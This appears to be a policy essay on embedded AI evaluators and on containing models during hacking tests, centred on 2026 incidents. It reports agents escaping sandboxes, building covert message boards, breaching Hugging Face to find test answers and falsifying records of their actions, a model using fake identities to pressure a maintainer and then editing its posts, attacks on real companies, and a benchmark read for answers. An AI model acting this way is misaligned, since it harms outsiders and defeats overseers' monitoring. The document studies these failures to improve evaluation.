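Outside evaluators working inside the company could check a random sample of the model's training tasks for ones that reward cheating. Anthropic screens these tasks, but has acknowledged that it trained on some problematic ones before noticing. A sample would reveal fairly little to a competitor, because such data is mainly valuable in bulk.

Evaluators can assess a model during training without delaying its release by testing saved checkpoints while training continues. As a first step, they could write tests for the developer to run on its own checkpoints. This would protect the developer's secrets, but the developer would see the evaluators' questions.

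### Resident inspectors in other industries

Long-term inspectors are normal in some industries that guard their information closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps a continuous presence at the institutions it supervises that have more than $500 billion in assets. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with resident bank examiners, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

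The comparison with bank examiners and nuclear inspectors supports the claim that outsiders can work among a company's secrets for years, but it is much weaker on authority. Examiners and inspectors work for the government and have a legal right to be there. An embedded AI evaluator is there by agreement, so the developer can choose the organisation, negotiate the terms and decline to renew the agreement. Examiners and inspectors also have established rules to apply, whereas Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

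### The two pilots

In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. The pilot covered the monitors' reach and accuracy, but METR does not report testing whether staff acted on the alerts. The pilot was a one-off, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned.

In the second pilot, at OpenAI in July and August, a team investigated how the company's agents had behaved during the Hugging Face incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team consisted of two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because early drafts of the report raised questions and OpenAI agreed to more visits.

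The investigators could not query the model involved, so they couldn't test whether it would behave the same way again in the same situation. They also had no direct access to the infrastructure data. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, far more than the three investigators could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. An estimated 10% of the activity of the original agents was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, the original agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their actions.

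The pilots are good evidence that outsiders can learn something useful inside a company within weeks, but weaker evidence about whole companies, because each covered a narrow subject with very few people.

### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues identify seven matters that a developer and its evaluators need to settle before they start:

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
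| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of agents, limits on agents, model alignment | All three at a minimum, and more later |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | All three, with the developer giving reasons for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come, if not continuously? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | On a schedule, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes |
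| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government if the problem remains |

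The case for continuous work is that a company's internal systems keep changing. Suppose a weakness appears at a random time of year and lasts L days before a routine update happens to remove it. The chance that it overlaps with a single visit of V days is about:

(V + L) / 365

For a three-week visit and a weakness that lasts 30 days, this gives 51/365, or about 14%. Four such visits, evenly spaced, raise the chance to about 56%. Evaluators who are always present will be there for every such weakness, though they may not notice it.

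Occasional visits have other drawbacks. A developer that chooses the dates can invite evaluators when it expects good results, and a fixed schedule lets it improve appearances before each visit. Unannounced visits would avoid both problems, but they are hard to arrange when evaluators need vetting, company laptops and supervised access.

Under the recommendations, the developer would see each report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. It could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redactions were material to the conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan listing the recommendations it intends to adopt, and report on its progress.

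Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could ease developers' fears about their reputations by letting them withdraw before the evaluators publish. This option is hard to reconcile with the above, because a developer could use it to stop a damaging report.

### The pledges, and what Anthropic has done

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. They would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) describes his pledge as covering desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella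 of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

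In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out criteria for evaluators, including that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A ban on shareholding is not enough, because evaluators can have other financial ties, as Accenture does as a paid partner and major customer.

The same update announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a bigger step towards Amodei's pledge. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. METR publishes its own results without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what belongs in those categories. The company also works with SecureBio and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

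The first major results came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

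METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than an unexplained gap, but readers still have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently had they seen it.

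The arrangement still allowed disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI announced that outsiders would be able to assess its models during training. It named no partners and set no terms of access, and it said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work. The details followed on 16 November, in OpenAI's announcement of agreements with four organisations:

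| Assessor | What it will examine | Time or resources |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internals | What happens inside models during training, to help find and fix problems | Researchers working with OpenAI's own |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that existing tests may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records |
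| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run that it and OpenAI have selected. The two have also tentatively agreed to another test of OpenAI's monitors. Outside evaluators are now doing clearly more work than in the early pilots, with Apollo's team alone accounting for 24 person-months, compared with less than one for METR's first pilot at Anthropic.

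Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of four areas, which OpenAI has turned into claims for Apollo to test. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This largely follows a design from Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims.

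Some of these claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. One clear attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the third claim. If Apollo checked 30,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts, the rule of three would put the rate of attempts below about one in 10,000, assuming Apollo recognised every attempt. That would still allow up to about 100 attempts in a million sessions.

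### Who controls publication at OpenAI

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

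Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the most detailed terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. It cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, although it will have access to at least one. If that model deceived its testers, the public would not learn this from Transluce's report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

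Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses, but its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its role is closer to helping with internal testing than to checking the company's claims for the public.

These terms are still better than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, under which testers needed written approval to publish anything and had to keep the terms confidential. Apollo and Transluce have both said publicly what they agreed to. But the restriction on internal models closely resembles the old rule on versions never released to the public.

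### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

Transluce, one of the assessors, wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

Apollo must also involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on a pre-approved list, even if the employee made contact first. A worried employee who isn't on the list therefore can't discuss their concerns with Apollo privately. Some may decide not to approach Apollo at all after the dismissals in October.

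Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them "deep access" to highly sensitive models and research tools. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally.

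OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, though he notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge. He welcomes the choice of credible partners, especially since OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

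The critics are right about the pledge. The lack of standards can justify starting small, but it doesn't explain the gap well, because Anthropic faced the same problem and gave METR broader access a month earlier. OpenAI describes this as a first phase, and Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with deeper access, though the details are not final.

### Exposed secrets

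Embedded evaluators encounter more secrets than remote testers do, sometimes by accident, as when they overhear a conversation about an unrelated project. A developer can limit what evaluators can access, keep them away from unrelated teams, give them company laptops and check any notes they take out. Each precaution also makes it a little harder for evaluators to make unexpected discoveries, which are one of the main reasons for working on site.

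Working on site is safer for some secrets, because evaluators don't need remote logins and the developer controls the computers and the building. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under strict contracts might be less likely to pass on trade secrets than ordinary employees, some of whom can move straight to a competitor. This is plausible for paid staff with enforceable contracts, but nobody has tested it over several years.

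Legal exposure is harder to control. A court can order a company to hand over material that evaluators collect, as a judge did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. While assessments remain voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them.

### Evaluators who grow too close

Evaluators who spend months in a developer's office may come to like the staff, adopt their assumptions or hope for a job there. The danger grows with the length of the stay, which is a drawback of the continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues recommend. They suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the developer periodically review the findings. These reviewers would need to see at least some of the confidential evidence, since otherwise they could check only whether the argument is coherent.

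American banking has a precedent for dealing with job offers, since certain senior bank examiners may not take paid work from an institution for a year after supervising it. OpenAI's agreements also include cooling-off periods. Acquisition offers can tempt whole companies in the same way. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

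METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff can compare the two companies' practices and may recognise at one a weakness they have seen at the other. But a mistake in METR's methods could distort the public's view of both companies, and each has reason to worry about METR's staff carrying what they learn at one company to the other. Using separate teams would ease that worry but would need more of the few people who can do this work.

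## Keeping a model under test from harming outsiders

Securing the weights and vetting testers protects the developer, but a secure test environment must also protect everyone else from the model. This is harder because the features that make a test informative often also make it dangerous.

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a guarded network. To see everything it can do, they switch off its safeguards and give it hacking tools and many hours of computing time. They may also connect it to the internet, where a real attacker would look for software and advice. A model set up like this may attack someone outside the test.

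Hacking tests are more likely than most to harm outsiders. Anthropic notes that these tests push models to persist and look for ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times.

In the summer of 2026, models from several developers reached real computer systems during hacking tests. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguished three causes in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: OpenAI's agents found a way out of their confinement, Anthropic's and Meta's models were connected to the internet by mistake, and UK AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about the others.

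### OpenAI's models get past a restriction

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, in a sandbox with no direct internet access. The models could install software only through Artifactory, a program that fetches public software packages and stores copies of them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to reach the internet, and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the prototype did most of the damage.

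OpenAI's later technical report describes two months of warnings. On 8 May, a training task accidentally required online files that the agent couldn't reach, and the agent tried to get out through Artifactory. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using a password that OpenAI had given to all of them, until they had a working message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity.

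On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, Artifactory failed under the agents' heavy activity, and investigators then found that an intruder had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, removed the shared password from new runs, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents regained internet access through a different flaw.

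Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, 22 days after the June alert, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

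The missed warnings are harder to excuse than unknown software flaws, which no tester can rule out. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. It also concluded that the safeguards around its public products, which it had left off for the test, would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

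### A connection left open at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. All six took place in test environments built by the security firm Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the connection was open, so the models didn't need to break out of the test environment to reach the internet.

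The first search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked as if they might involve the internet, and found no further case as serious. Anthropic describes the four incidents in its September assessment:

| Model | What happened | How it treated signs that the target was real |
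|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code in a public software library, where 15 real systems installed it, and got into a security firm's database | Kept describing the internet as simulated, and continued |
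| Internal research model | Scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided at first that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run had carried the same risk, a tester who ran 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing at least one incident. But the risk was uneven, since four of the six runs used the same task, the one with the unlucky company name.

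Anthropic changed its mind about how much the models were to blame. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning usually treated the targets as simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had rerun the models from partway through the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's original decision to stop was partly luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

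The open connection explains how the models reached real companies, but only partly explains what they did there. Two of the three organisations in the July report had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

Irregular's mistake affected other clients too. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models, also under test at Irregular, had broken into a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had got internet access by mistake and exploited a weakness at another company. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, *The Information* also reported that the model had altered that company's systems, but Meta had not confirmed this.

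Irregular pointed out, correctly, that none of this involved a sophisticated escape. That makes the firm look worse, because a closed connection is a basic requirement. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), the security specialist Matthew Mittelsteadt listed a closed connection among "basic control measures". A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had since cut off internet access for all the models it tests, and would not restore access until it had a new process for containing them.

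### UK AISI's test with internet access

While comparing a new cyber range with an older one, UK AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

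In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases because people were careful, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

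The share of runs affected differed greatly between models. The last column gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

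Mythos 5 was probably more prone to this behaviour than the other models, but the figures are weaker evidence of this than they appear. The intervals assume that the runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and it left accounts that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token from another company's agent. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent think that the task had no solution within the rules.

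On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testers began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had started three days earlier, on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

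In this case, the agents stayed inside AISI's sandbox and used a connection that AISI had given them. The problem was unclear limits. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it didn't explain what they could do on the open internet. AISI says such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. It also admits that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

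AISI planned an independent review by METR, and in August the two were still deciding its scope. By October 2026, when Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

### A false tip to the police

Live internet access also led to unintended actions in a test unrelated to hacking. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action. Claude models had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic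 considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the summer's incidents.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. The model had been assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, and one of those pages was about the murder. Its instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal details and destructive submissions, but not forms in general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

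Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a broad response to a problem that had little practical effect, but it fits the evidence. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models and the task was harmless, so developers can't protect outsiders just by taking extra care with the models that are best at hacking.

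### The parts of a secure test environment

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and AISI published its own lessons. Their advice overlaps heavily. The table below combines it with some obvious additions. It also includes estimates, based on the published accounts, of whether each part would have prevented the incidents.

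| Part | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Irregular's tests | UK AISI | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation | Probably | No | No | No |
| Control of outgoing connections | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy credentials | Partly | No | No | No |
| Target names that match no real domain | No | Some cases | No | No |
| Explicit scope | Doubtful | Some cases | Perhaps | Probably |
| Solvable tasks | Partly | Some cases | Some runs | No |
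| Live monitoring | Yes, if staff had acted on it | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Stop conditions | Yes | Some cases | Partly | No |
| Incident notice | No | No | Perhaps | No |

Sandbox isolation failed only at OpenAI, where two agents took control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. Anthropic now asks testers to have the model try to break the isolation before the real test begins. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, internet access stays off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. As with other red-teaming, a few failed escapes don't rule out a success in the thousands of runs that follow.

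Restricting outgoing connections would have helped in more cases than any other measure. Anthropic's default is to allow no connection except to the model itself, keep the access keys outside the sandbox, and run a check before every evaluation. Such a check can be as simple as having a program inside the sandbox try to reach an ordinary website, and not starting the test if it gets an answer. This would probably have exposed Irregular's mistake within seconds.

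Partial access is harder to secure because every permitted connection is a possible way out. At OpenAI, the only permitted connection led to Artifactory, and the agents got out through it. When the American firm Frontier Security tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, it blocked most of the web but let the sandbox reach certain addresses, including GitHub, to maintain its software. According to ComplexDiscovery, Kimi K3 downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answers instead of solving the task. The mistake harmed nobody, but it spoiled the test. Testers need to check the permitted addresses and the software behind each one as carefully as the sandbox itself.

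Dummy credentials are passwords and keys that work only inside the test. OpenAI had given many of its workloads the same working password for Artifactory. Agents used it to build their message board and later to gain administrator access. A separate, short-lived password for each run would have made both harder and let investigators identify the run responsible. It would not have stopped the agents from using passwords they found on the public internet, which Hugging Face users had left exposed. Testers can also plant a false password that no legitimate solution needs, so that any attempt to use it raises an alarm.

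A fictional target should have a name that cannot lead to a real website. Internet standards reserve certain endings for this purpose, such as ".test". Using one would have prevented Opus 4.7's attack on the real company, and probably the similar attack by OpenAI's model. But a name ending in ".test" makes it obvious that the exercise is artificial. A tester who wants a more natural name can buy the domain first.

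Explicit scope means telling the model what it may attack, what it may do and where it must not go. Anthropic recommends giving these limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). Once a description proves false, the model has to work out what else is untrue. In Irregular's tests, Mythos 5 reached the convenient conclusion that the internet was simulated. An instruction still applies when the connection turns out to be open. Clear scope would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, which misjudged its permission. It might have helped less with Mythos 5, which kept going in most situations where it was not certain.

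An impossible task encourages a model to look for solutions elsewhere. The first known attempt to get out through OpenAI's Artifactory was made by an agent that could not access its files, and two of the Irregular incidents began when a model had trouble reaching its fictional target. Testers can guard against this by completing the task themselves by the intended route and by checking before each run that the target is online. AISI has added such checks, but they do not fully solve the problem, because some of its agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

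Martin considered the lack of live monitoring the common failure. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs that Anthropic reported in July, and the harm would already have happened. Anthropic's new monitor checks actions before they take effect. If the model seems to be escaping or has unexpectedly reached the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

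How good such a monitor must be depends on how often the model misbehaves. If testers do N runs, a share a of them go out of bounds, and the monitor misses a share m of those, the expected number that get through is:

N × a × m

For Mythos 5 at AISI, N × a was 9, so a monitor that missed one in ten would have let through about 0.9 runs on average. Reducing that to 0.1 would require a monitor that missed no more than about one in 90.

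Some monitors also miss important incidents. When Anthropic tested several kinds on its earlier incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident because it was misled by the model's claim that everything was simulated. Monitoring network traffic is less vulnerable to this problem, since a connection to an outside address looks the same regardless of the model's reasoning. Network traffic exposed the agent at AISI.

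An alert only helps if somebody is ready to stop the test. OpenAI's staff had good information on 27 June and let the run continue. With a rule written in advance, such as "any unexplained contact between agents ends the run", the people on call would not have had to decide on the spot whether a strange result justified stopping the run. Testers also need a rule for restarting. OpenAI resumed two days after it discovered that its package service had been taken over, without understanding the message board.

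The model also needs a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task. A button marked "I can't finish this" is easy to add, and when a model uses it, testers learn about a broken task.

Notifying other testers of an incident cannot undo the harm already done, but it may prevent more. Anthropic identified its three July incidents on the 24th, AISI's runs began on the 25th, and Anthropic published its findings on the 30th, two days after AISI shut down its test. A standing agreement to warn all testers of a model within a day might have led AISI to reconsider its open connection, although OpenAI's public disclosure on the 21st had not. Notice also matters to the people affected, who may not know that a model has been in their systems.

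### What testers lose by closing off a test

An agent without internet access can't download a tool it needs. If it then fails, testers can't be sure whether it lacked the skill or only the software. They can install the likely tools in advance, but a capable model may need one they didn't think of, and its score will then be too low by an unknown amount. This also makes it hard to compare scores from before and after internet access was removed, since a model may score lower than its predecessor only because it had fewer tools.

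Closed tests can also miss some kinds of behaviour. AISI said it had never before observed an agent attempt social engineering against real people. In a range that contained only computers, the agent would have had nobody to deceive. Testers can fill this gap by simulating people as well as machines, as AISI has since done in the mock open-source projects it used to test GPT-6 Astra.

Models may behave differently in a simulation if they recognise it. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that newer models took harmful actions less often, but in every harmful case the model had first correctly stated that its surroundings were simulated. It is unclear whether the models would have done the same on the real internet, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results there. A more realistic simulation would help answer this question, but realistic details in a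 hacking exercise also make it easy for a model to mistake a real company for part of the exercise.

Testers can resolve part of this conflict by measuring a model's ability separately from whether it respects unstated limits. When they test ability, they can state the limits clearly, because telling a model to leave everything outside a practice network alone doesn't affect whether it can break into that network. To test whether the model respects unstated limits, they have to leave some limits unstated, so they should run that test in a sealed environment that contains any harm. AISI's July exercise was meant to test ability, but it ran on the open internet and accidentally became a test of whether the model respected unstated limits.

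Some tests will still need a live connection. AISI intends to require testers to justify access each time, and is building into its cyber ranges the finer network controls that all its other evaluations already had. For unreleased models, Anthropic will work with outside testers to determine whether a run that leaves its declared scope can be reliably detected and halted.

These conditions reduce testers' independence. A developer that helps decide whether a test is safe to run has some influence over which tests take place, and if it also operates the monitor, it can see the tester's private methods. Testers can run their own monitors and agree in advance which alerts they will share, though small organisations may struggle to afford a monitor.

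### Less testing or better testing

The case for less testing is that the tests themselves caused the damage in these incidents, with no criminal involved. Testers removed the safeguards, told the models to attack something, and in several cases left internet access open. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." In her view, talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Testers also run these exercises so often that even a very rare failure will eventually happen.

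The models would have had the same tendencies even if nobody had tested them. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added one. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

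This defence is limited because the testers learned something valuable mostly by accident, and in doing so harmed people who hadn't agreed to take part. Anthropic's later simulations show that testers can learn much of the same without harming anyone. In one rebuilt hacking exercise, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Models may behave differently outside a simulation, but these figures allow a comparison between models that the real incidents could not provide.

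The incidents are therefore a reason to improve tests, and to run fewer in which a model with its safeguards off has an open connection and nobody is watching. A temporary halt is a reasonable response to a serious failure. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents and restarted them under the new practices within weeks, by the end of August. A longer halt would mean either releasing models with less knowledge of what they can do or delaying their release.

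Testers have little shared guidance on how to keep a model from harming outsiders during a test. Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of Gray Swan, told Semafor that even testers who follow all the existing advice "probably need new best practices". In August, OpenAI said that Irregular was preparing a white paper on containing models and running hacking tests securely. OpenAI also said it would bring together government institutes, independent testers and other developers to strengthen common practices. Anthropic has more concrete rules, but they bind only the organisations that test its models.

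## What companies do with the findings

Even a safe and well-designed test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. That process can stall at any of several steps: the developer has to receive the finding, reproduce it, judge how serious it is, fix the cause and test again, and somebody has to decide what to tell the public and when.

Follow-up on the universal jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5, for example, stalled at the retest. The jailbreak had worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, even when the model was acting as an agent.

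### From the report to the retest

Invited testers know whom to tell about a flaw, but someone who finds one from an ordinary account may not, and may keep quiet without a safe harbour. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, by Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, describes companies' policies and their enforcement as potential barriers to outside evaluation.

The developer's engineers next try to make the failure happen again. Because a model's answers vary, a real flaw can look like a false alarm. If a jailbreak works one time in ten and an engineer tries it five times, there is a 59% chance that every attempt fails (0.9⁵). The engineer would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Testers can prevent this mistake by reporting how often the jailbreak worked.

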